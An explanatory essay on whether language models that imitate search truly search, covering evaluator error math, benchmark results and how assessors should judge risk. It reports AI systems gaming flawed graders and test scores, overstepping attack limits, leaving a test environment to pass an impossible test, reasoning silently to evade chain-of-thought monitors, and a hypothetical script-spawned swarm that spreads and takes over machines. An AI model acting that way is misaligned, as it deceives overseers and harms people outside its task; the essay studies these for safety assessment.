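### A problem with 20 steps

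Suppose a problem takes 20 right steps in a row, and half the steps a model proposes are right. When the model finishes an answer, it receives the result of a reliable correctness check.

A model that can't evaluate individual steps has to write all 20, check the answer, and start over if the answer is wrong. The chance that all 20 steps are right is (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576. The model therefore needs that many attempts of 20 steps each on average, or about 21 million proposed steps.

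A model with perfect evaluation drops each wrong step at once and proposes another. It needs two proposals on average for each right step, so 40 in all.

Now suppose the evaluator accepts every right step but also accepts 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts the 50 right ones and 5 of the 50 wrong ones, so 50 of every 55 accepted steps, or 91%, are right. The chance that a full pass of 20 accepted steps contains no mistake is (50/55)<sup>20</sup>, or about 15%, so the model needs about 6.7 passes. Each pass takes about 36 proposals, because the evaluator accepts only 55 in 100, so the model needs about 245 proposals in total.

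The same reasoning works for any share *e* of wrong steps that the evaluator accepts. A pass takes 40/(1 + *e*) proposals and succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *e*)<sup>20</sup>, so

average number of proposed steps = 40 × (1 + *e*)<sup>19</sup>.

| Wrong steps accepted | Accepted steps that are right | Passes that succeed | Proposed steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 48 |
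| 10% | 91% | 15% | 245 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.03% | 89,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.0001% | 21 million |

The formula does not depend on how the model learned to evaluate. A model that wrongly accepts one bad step in ten needs 245 steps, whether it learned to prune by copying people's notes or through reinforcement learning. A flawed imitation of pruning can therefore bring nearly all the benefit. In this example it cuts the work by a factor of about 86,000, and perfect evaluation would cut it only by a further factor of six. A model with no evaluator would have to get about 88% of its steps right to do as well.

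Imitating a search without evaluating the steps brings no benefit. Suppose a model writes "that's wrong, let me try something else" after half its steps, regardless of whether they are right. Half the steps it keeps are still wrong, so it still needs about a million passes, and each pass now takes 40 proposals. It proposes about 42 million steps in total, twice as many as the model that never reconsiders, although its text looks much more like a search.

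Training history still matters indirectly, because it affects the error rate. A model that learned to judge steps from human text may judge familiar kinds of steps well and unfamiliar ones badly. If its rate of accepting wrong steps rises from 10% to 50% on a new kind of problem, the search takes 89,000 steps instead of 245. This is a better argument that imitators are limited than the claim that they can't search, and measuring how well a model spots mistakes in unfamiliar work would test it.

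The calculation assumes that each step is right or wrong independently of the others, and that the evaluator's mistakes are independent too. Real models probably violate both assumptions. When the same network proposes the steps and judges them, it is likely to accept the mistakes it tends to make. Suppose that at one of the 20 steps, the model proposes the right move only 1% of the time and always accepts its usual mistake. The average number of proposed steps then rises from 245 to about 22,000. If the model also rejects the right move at that step, it never solves the problem.

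On a problem with 100 steps, the model needs about 2.5 million proposals if the evaluator accepts 10% of wrong steps, but about 540 if the evaluator accepts 1%. An imperfect evaluator makes much longer problems practical, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of steps if the model has to start over after every failed pass.

### Learning from failed attempts

Reasoning models can use their failed attempts when they try again, because those attempts stay in the chain of thought. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) worked out when searching this way takes fewer attempts than sampling independent ones.

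In their model, a problem takes at most *n* steps, with at most *W* options at each. The system makes an attempt, and if the attempt fails, it *reflects*, meaning that it picks out one step as the mistake. It then tries again with everything so far in view. The main result rests on four assumptions:

- As long as an attempt is still on a correct path, the chance that the next step is right is at least γ, which can be very small.
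- Once the same first mistake has turned up in *m* failed attempts, each reflection on it picks out that first mistake, and not a later one, with probability at least *p*.
- Each time the system flags a step, that step becomes less likely relative to the alternatives by a factor of e<sup>η</sup>.
- The system restarts from the beginning or from an earlier point, but never from a point that includes a flagged step.

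Under these assumptions, the system finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − δ after at most about

*nWm* + (*nW*/*pη*) × log(1/γ) + (1/*p*²) × log(1/δ)

attempts, ignoring some smaller logarithmic factors. This grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of independent attempts grows exponentially, because each extra step multiplies it by at least some fixed number, which was 2 in the example above.

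In the 20-step problem, the model needs far fewer steps if it can locate its mistakes. Suppose each step has two options, one right and one wrong, and the model can't judge a step as it writes it. After each failure, though, it always finds its first mistake and starts the next attempt there with the other option. It will choose wrongly at 10 of the 20 steps on average, so it needs about 11 attempts. Because each new attempt keeps the steps before the mistake, the model proposes about 125 steps in total instead of 21 million.

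Finding the *first* mistake is essential. Rejecting the first step rules out half of the 1,048,576 ways through the problem, while rejecting a finished attempt, or just its last step, rules out only one. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection finds mistakes only in the second half of an attempt until it has eliminated all of those, the model's chance of getting the first step right stays the same for 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> attempts, where *n* is the number of steps. That is about 1,000 attempts for 20 steps and about 10<sup>15</sup> for 100.

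The result allows for some error in evaluation. If the system detects mistakes a few steps late, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the delay, but not with the length of the whole problem. If it sometimes flags correct steps as mistakes, the number of attempts grows in proportion to how often it flags any one of them. Encouraging steps that look good is riskier than discouraging steps that look bad, because encouraging a wrong step makes success less likely, and a system often can't confirm that a step is right without solving the problem.

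The bound depends only weakly on γ, so a model can recover steps it would hardly ever propose. Suppose the right step starts with a probability of one in a million and a single wrong alternative has the remaining probability. Independent sampling takes about a million tries to find the right step. If η is 1, the right step becomes more likely than the wrong one after the system flags the wrong one 14 times. This is relevant to the fear that a model can't find ideas people wouldn't have written. Evaluation can promote an idea that imitation left very unlikely, though not one that imitation gave zero probability, since γ must be above zero.

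Wolf and colleagues also show that a model could learn all this by imitation. If it trains on transcripts of an efficient search and predicts each next step accurately enough, it succeeds nearly as often as the original search. The data it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the problem, but it must also predict more accurately as the search gets longer, because one bad prediction can ruin the remaining steps. This supports the view that a good enough imitation of search works as search, provided there are transcripts of an efficient search to imitate.

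For reinforcement learning, Wolf and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which a system adds one attempt at a time and chooses it as well as possible given noisy reflections. The best rule is the one they assumed, with η = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is now the probability that a flagged step is wrong. If reflections are right 90% of the time, each flag should divide the odds of choosing that step by nine. If they are right half the time, the system should ignore them. Nobody has shown that real training arrives at this rule, and Wolf and colleagues present it as a possible explanation of why search-like text appears.

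### How close real models come

The four assumptions hold only for an unusually disciplined reasoner. Wolf and colleagues tested one of them with chains of arithmetic and solved equations. They put a single error in each and asked a small Qwen model to find the first wrong step. The model often found it, but sometimes pointed to a later step. These problems were short and orderly, and mistakes in open research are harder to locate.

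They also followed small DeepSeek reasoning models through competition mathematics problems, stopping them about every thousand tokens to estimate their chance of success from that point. The chance usually rose in several stages during successful attempts, while in failed ones it fluctuated but stayed low. Most written self-corrections, such as "wait", changed the chance very little and some reduced it, but a few raised it greatly and may account for much of the overall benefit.

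The assumption about restarting often fails. Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models loop back to lines they have already rejected, and that this explains many of their failures. In such a loop, the model has evaluated the line correctly but doesn't act on the evaluation.

*ReAPO* (2026) directly compares revising with starting over. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on the same kind of competition problems, using either independent attempts or pairs of attempts. In each pair, the model was given its first attempt and a checker's result showing that it had failed, then tried again. Independent attempts did slightly better when there were only a few, but pairs did better when there were many, matching the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with roughly 1,200 responses, about 1.7 times fewer.

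That saving is real but far from exponential. The setup allowed only one revision, and the checker indicated only that the attempt had failed, not where. If the model could rarely find its first mistake on its own, the theory would predict little gain. The experiment is consistent with the theory but hardly tests its main claim, which concerns long sequences of revisions.

### Tasks without a reliable check

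So far, we have assumed that every finished answer comes with a trustworthy verdict. Computer-checked proofs come close to this, but most work doesn't. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

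Missing evaluation explains only part of this. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings and kept going in the same direction. By the definition of search used here, they generated alternatives and obtained reasonable evaluations, but didn't use those evaluations to choose what to pursue.

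Both agents also pruned badly at the start. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, after rejecting promising hypotheses based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Rejecting a hypothesis also rules out everything that would have followed from it, so an early rejection saves the most work if it is correct and does the most damage if it is mistaken. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent, so they were not short of resources.

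Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Both models are older than the best now available, but newer models also have trouble with ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

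Results on the Remote Labor Index are more mixed. Its projects are real freelance commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to Epoch AI's page on the *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

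Agents still fall short on most of these freelance projects, even though the best model solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. But the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months was very fast, and the lack of an automatic check didn't prevent it. Scores on the freelance projects and on FrontierMath aren't on a common scale, so they don't show whether the gap is growing. Unlike a research question, a freelance project also comes with a client's brief, which gives an agent something definite to judge its work against.

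Better evaluation seems to have contributed to the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported an intermediate best score of 15.8%, notes that agents tend to overrate their own work. The researchers added a second agent to act as a demanding client. It opened the files and compared them with the brief, and the first agent revised its work until the second was satisfied or the budget ran out. The researchers say this improved the results and made larger budgets more useful, but they don't report by how much.

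They also found that success did not fall as projects took professionals longer. Longer projects should have failed more often if each hour of work simply added more steps that could go wrong. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours. Both quick jobs require judging something as it is heard or played, so they may be hard because the models evaluate poorly, although the researchers didn't test this.

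### When search finds the evaluator's mistakes

An unreliable evaluator slows a search down and can also lead it to a bad option. A search selects for high scores, and an option can score well because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. The more options a system compares, the more likely it is to find one that the evaluator overrates.

Suppose most attempts at a task score up to 90 out of 100, but each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worthless and scoring 100 because the evaluator makes a mistake. A system that makes 10 attempts and keeps the best has a 0.1% chance of ending up with a worthless one. With 10,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is more than 99.9%, even though the evaluator is just as accurate in all three cases. The system can end up with a worthless attempt without intending any deception, because it only has to choose the highest score.

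A checker that only passes or fails each answer has the same problem when right answers are rare. Suppose the final check in the 20-step problem wrongly passes one wrong answer in 1,000. The model whose step evaluator accepts 10% of wrong steps gets 15% of its finished answers right, so more than 99% of the answers that pass are right. The model that can't evaluate steps gets only about one answer in a million right, while about 1,000 wrong ones in a million pass. It will get a passing answer after about 1,000 attempts, and that answer will almost certainly be wrong. More attempts don't help, because wrong answers that pass accumulate 1,000 times faster than right ones.

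Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in a standard benchmark, used its original tests as the checker, and ran a much larger hidden set of tests to see which solutions worked. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models.

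Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm of accepting a faulty program. Even ignoring the compute that attempts use, the best number to allow was often less than 10, because problems that take many attempts are usually hard, and a passing solution to a hard problem is more likely to be false. When errors were harmful enough, a weak model did best by making no attempt. The models they tested are long out of date, but the argument applies to any model and any checker with false positives. It doesn't apply to a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, although even a valid proof is of little use if someone has stated the wrong theorem.

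For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both the AI's work and the professional's. It adjusted the judge's threshold until the overall pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. On two newer models, the judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a judge like this may be good enough to compare systems but a poor target for a search.

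One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model that the picture did not show. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the problem, but a judge that can't reliably operate the software sees only the picture. The account doesn't indicate whether GPT-5.5 tried other approaches first, so this isn't proof of search against a judge, though it is the kind of result that such a search would find.

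In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra. He considers it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, but training could easily produce such a habit. Reinforcement learning generates and scores a huge number of attempts, so it is also a search against a checker. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained against a flawed checker may learn to exploit the flaws instead of solving the tasks. Such a model would not need to search for the checker's mistakes in use, because it would already have learned to exploit them during training.

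## Which reading matters for a brief episode of strong optimization

Functionalists and skeptics disagree about whether a model that imitates search is searching, but both assume that the answer matters. Some writers on AI risk argue that it doesn't, because a strongly optimized result is dangerous in itself, just as a working recipe for a poison is equally dangerous whether a chemist derived it or copied it from a book. Yudkowsky's scale of optimization power fits this view, since it measures only the outcome.

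### A script for getting paperclips

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues for this view with a story about a model that only predicts text. The model probably has better intuition than any human who ever lived, but it has no goals and no memory, and it can think for only about ten seconds at a time. It can use only what the rest of the world knows, what its prompt contains, and what it can work out in those ten seconds.

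A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script. The script would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all of that code.

The user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what could have happened if they had. The script might have crashed, or placed a lot of orders and done little harm. In the worst version, one copy of the model notices that the copies answering the script's requests aren't coordinating, and starts rewriting the script so that they can. Later copies improve it again and spread to other computers, using a command they find in the user's history. One branch starts storing its results in a database, finds that it is much better organized than the others,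 and shuts them down. The result is an optimizer powerful enough to kill the user, although nobody trained the model to build one and the model never wanted to.

Each step takes something for granted about where the options come from, what judges them and what carries them out.

| Step | Generation | Evaluation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposes the script | One answer, shaped by training | A rough estimate that the script could work | None, unless the user runs it |
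| The script runs | The model lists ideas | None | The computer obeys whatever code comes back |
| Copies rewrite the script | Each copy suggests improvements | Copies can tell a better script from a worse one | Copies can reach the rest of the cluster |
| One branch takes over | Many competing programs | The branch compares itself with the others | It can stop the others, and nobody stops it |

In the first step, the model answers a question without needing to search, because training has made it good at answering questions. According to Veedrac, the search happens during training, before anyone could get hurt, and in whatever the answer sets off afterwards.

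The script isn't a search either, because it runs every idea without comparing them. It probably wouldn't run at all. Veedrac points out that the command it uses to call the model is a guess. The script as printed also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so it would leave the idea blank in its request for code.

The danger comes from the last two steps, and both need evaluation that works. But nothing in the story counts paperclips. The winning branch wins because it is well organized, and a swarm of programs that selected only for organization could become very well organized without obtaining any paperclips. For the swarm to optimize for paperclips, as Veedrac says it does, some copy has to check which ideas produced paperclips and drop the rest. If the copies only wrote text that sounded like such checks, the script would keep producing more programs without making progress toward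 any particular goal. The story makes a good case that a model can give a dangerous answer without searching, but the system that grows out of the answer does have to search.

### Agents and optimization power

A commenter objected that the story treats agency, or acting in pursuit of goals, as independent of optimization power. The commenter thought this was clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. In a separate exchange, the story's author described agency as mainly a way to use power, not a source of it. Being an agent doesn't make a dog dangerous, for example.

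The dog example shows that agency can come with little optimization power, but it doesn't show that agency adds none. A system that acts, sees what happened and adjusts can get evaluations from the world that a system answering only once never receives. In the story, the underlying model is no smarter at the end than at the beginning, so all of the swarm's gains came from running the model in a loop, which supports the commenter's view.

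Another exchange narrows the claim that optimized results are dangerous in themselves. Someone pointed out that measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom takes extreme optimization but produces only a harmless number. The author replied that the measurement is safe because the task leaves so little freedom, while a book or a baseball optimized hard enough could end the world. A request for a plan or a program leaves far more room for harm than a request for a number.

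Once a harmful result exists, it makes no difference how the system found it. But someone deciding whether to release a system has no result to examine yet, so they must predict what it could do from how it works. "Imitated" means something different for each thing they need to know.

### How strong one run can become

More computation makes a run much stronger only if the system can tell better options from worse ones as it goes. In the earlier 20-step problem, a model given a thousand times the computation could solve problems of 29 steps if it couldn't evaluate its steps, 78 if it wrongly accepted a tenth of its bad steps, and 20,000 if it evaluated perfectly. For this question, a search is an imitation if its evaluations don't work, regardless of where the model learned to make them.

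In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven of them for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that runs the same model with far more computation, solved nine for $1,888. A third system, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved none.

The extra computation seems to have helped Astra, though a difference of two problems is small. Kimi K3 still did poorly with it. The scoring penalized wrong answers, so a system that recognized its own errors would have scored higher by submitting nothing. Every answer from the Kimi system contained major errors, which suggests it failed at judging its answers as well as at mathematics.

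The evaluation can come from outside the model. In an attack on a computer network, much of it comes from the target, because an attempt to get in either works or fails. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations. Its designers did not plant a route for attackers to find. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them, and adapt when they met something unfamiliar.

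Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a typical run by the model took about 15 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These bounded runs produced strong results, but under favorable conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Outside a test, an attacker would also have to gain that initial access and then avoid or outpace any defenders.

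The Astra models are among the strongest in the world, so their success isn't an example of a weak system having one strong episode. The weaker models in the two tests, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, failed completely, which is evidence against that scenario, but only from two models.

An assessor should also find out which tools the system will have. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested how well 12 models keep track of a changing state. Without tools, their accuracy fell below 50% between 19 and 31 steps. On one test, models that reasoned only in text scored 17% to 42%, while models that could use tools scored 76% to 94%. Training on traces of the ideal length added less than 3 percentage points. A model that loses track of the state in a long search may therefore become much stronger as soon as it can keep its records in a program, as the winning branch in Veedrac's story did with its database.

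### How far a run can depart from the record

An assessor usually has a record of what the system and its predecessors have done. How well that record predicts the next run depends on how the system learned its skill. Millidge expected systems that learned by imitation to stay near their past behavior, which would make past results a rough ceiling on future ones.

OpenAI's figures on *perplexity* suggest that this is no longer a safe assumption. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better), so it comes close to measuring imitation alone. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI measured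 perplexity on a small amount of text, and a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, these models became much more capable while hardly improving at imitation.

Much of that later training rewards success on checkable tasks, so an assessor should expect the biggest surprises on tasks of that kind. Breaking into Zero Energy, a network AISI had spent five months building, was one such task. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely, but that turned out to be a poor guide to what its successors would do.

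That was a change between models, but a single model can also depart from its own record if its testers used small budgets or left out its tools. The models that solved Zero Energy couldn't succeed by spotting a flaw the designers had planted. They may still have used only familiar techniques, just as the 3SUM algorithm mostly used published ingredients. A record of a system using each technique separately doesn't show whether it can combine them.

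Millidge's expectation is still reasonable for a system that only imitates and answers once. An assessor who wants to rely on that expectation needs the developer to confirm that there was no later training and that nobody will run the system thousands of times and keep the best result.

### What a run aims at

The user who asks for paperclips doesn't want anyone to take over the computer cluster, but wouldn't think to say so, because a person would take that for granted. Byrnes expects models that learned from human text to pick up the habit of respecting such unstated limits, and Cohen and Hutter's reassurance about imitators also depends on the imitators acting as people do. The relevant sense of "imitated" is therefore copying human scruples along with human skill, and it also matters whether those scruples survive later training.

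Models differ greatly in how often they pursue a higher score instead of doing the task. The security company Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 test scenarios, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's Bulgarian news report *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*. Presumably all of these models started from human text, so learning from people can't by itself explain why some behave so much better than others. Later training probably explains much of the difference.

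A good score on one test does not show that a model will do well on another. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI ran a different test, in which a model could attack outsiders who had nothing to do with its task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed a simulated attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

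Astra may have scored worse on AISI's test partly because it is more skilled. AISI counted completed attacks, and a less capable model may try and fail. But Astra often recognized the limits of its task in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. When AISI told it that anything not listed was off limits, it overstepped much less often. This suggests that it handled stated limits much better than unstated ones, which human habits were supposed to supply.

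Pressure to succeed can also change what a system aims at during a run. AISI found that a model had gone outside the test environment to try to pass a test that a setup error had made impossible. A run with a large budget and a very hard goal creates the same pressure, so an assessor should test a system on tasks it can't complete honestly.

### Whether the text would reveal it

Monitoring a run by reading its chain of thought works only if the text contributes to the result. If a model can do the work without writing it down, the text may look harmless while the model does something else.

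Models are getting better at this. In a report for AISI, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives one of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026): without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

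These minutes are estimates of a problem's difficulty, not of how long the model took. For example, in Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon*, the researcher asked models to answer problems immediately and looked for the difficulty at which they got half right. Another model estimated how many minutes a typical participant in a well-known American competition would need for each problem, so the scale is only approximate.

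A model that solves hard problems silently might be recognizing the type of problem and applying a method it knows, rather than searching. But the result makes it much less safe to assume that a model has done no serious work just because its text contains none.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in network design also help. They call the ability to reason without a chain of thought an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence linking this ability to text prediction. The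 link matters more now because OpenAI's pretraining is improving quickly again. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement in perplexity between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

Network design matters because writing text is only one way around the limit of a fixed number of layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a recurrent model can instead send its last layer's output back to its first layer as a long list of numbers, which nobody yet knows how to read reliably. Huginn already does something like this, and draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model too.

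The Russian business outlet Инк reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, so cost also gives a company that handles millions of requests a reason to prefer the stronger model.

A long run probably still leaves a readable record. Forty minutes of a student's work is a lot for a model to do silently, but it is far less than the 16 million tokens that went into the 3SUM discovery. AISI also considers monitoring useful when a harmful action would take long reasoning. The more likely problem is that a model works out one crucial step silently during a long, otherwise readable run.

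A model's written reasoning can influence its answer without mentioning everything else that did. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. In those cases, a reader who looked only for an open admission would miss the hint, even though the written steps helped produce the answer.

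Developers can also strengthen the connection between the text and the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage made the text more relevant to the final answer, and made models easier to monitor after other training had had the opposite effect. An assessor therefore can't settle this question once for a whole type of model, because the result depends on the model's latest training and on the task. The assessor has to repeat the deletion test on tasks like the dangerous one.

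### Two ways to misjudge a system

An assessor can mistake a working search for mimicry, or mimicry for a working search.

The first mistake leads to a system with too few restrictions. Its users may give it a large budget, tools and a clear goal because they believe it can only repeat what it has read. Nothing goes wrong until a run succeeds at something harmful, and a single run may be enough to cause that harm.

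The second mistake leads to unnecessary delays and restrictions, and to lost benefits if developers hold back a useful system. It can also create false confidence, since someone who reads careful-looking checks may trust the answer more than it deserves, as people did in the Arizona State study. An assessor who believes the text is the search may also rely on reading it as the main safeguard.

The first mistake can be much more expensive, so it makes sense to take precautions even when a working search is unlikely. Let *q* be the probability that the system can search well enough to cause a disaster, *H* the cost of the disaster, and *C* the cost of precautions that would prevent it. The precautions are worth taking if

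*q* × *H* > *C*.

If the disaster would cost 100 times as much as the precautions, the precautions are worth taking whenever *q* is above 1%. Suppose the assessor starts at 10% and runs a test that a system with a working search passes 90% of the time and a mimic passes 10% of the time. If the system fails, *q* falls to about 1.2%, which still justifies the precautions. A second failure would lower it to about 0.14%, but only if the tests are independent. Two tests with the same small computing budget are not independent, because a system that needs more computation would fail both.

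The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm a mimic can do by recalling something dangerous. If a system can recite a working attack, showing that it doesn't search does little to show that it's safe.

An assessor is more likely to miss a working search when arguing from a model's origins, since nearly every model began as an imitator. Testing the model with little compute or without tools also makes this mistake more likely. So does judging the search by what the model writes, as the maze and dot experiments showed, and this risk is growing as models do more of their work without writing it out.

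The opposite mistake is more likely when the test problems are old enough for a model to have memorized them, or when a program can judge the results. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically judged tests favor clear-cut tasks and so overstate what AI can do in real work. He writes that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks than well-known forecasts imply. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with excellent test scores could run a long research program without help. It gives less reason to doubt that the model could break into a network, because the target's responses show the attacker what worked.

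Two assessors can also make opposite mistakes about the same system. Suppose a model compares its options in its activations and writes a chain of thought unrelated to that comparison. One assessor finds that the text doesn't influence the model's choices and concludes that the model can't search. The other sees results that only a search could produce and sets up a monitor to read the text.
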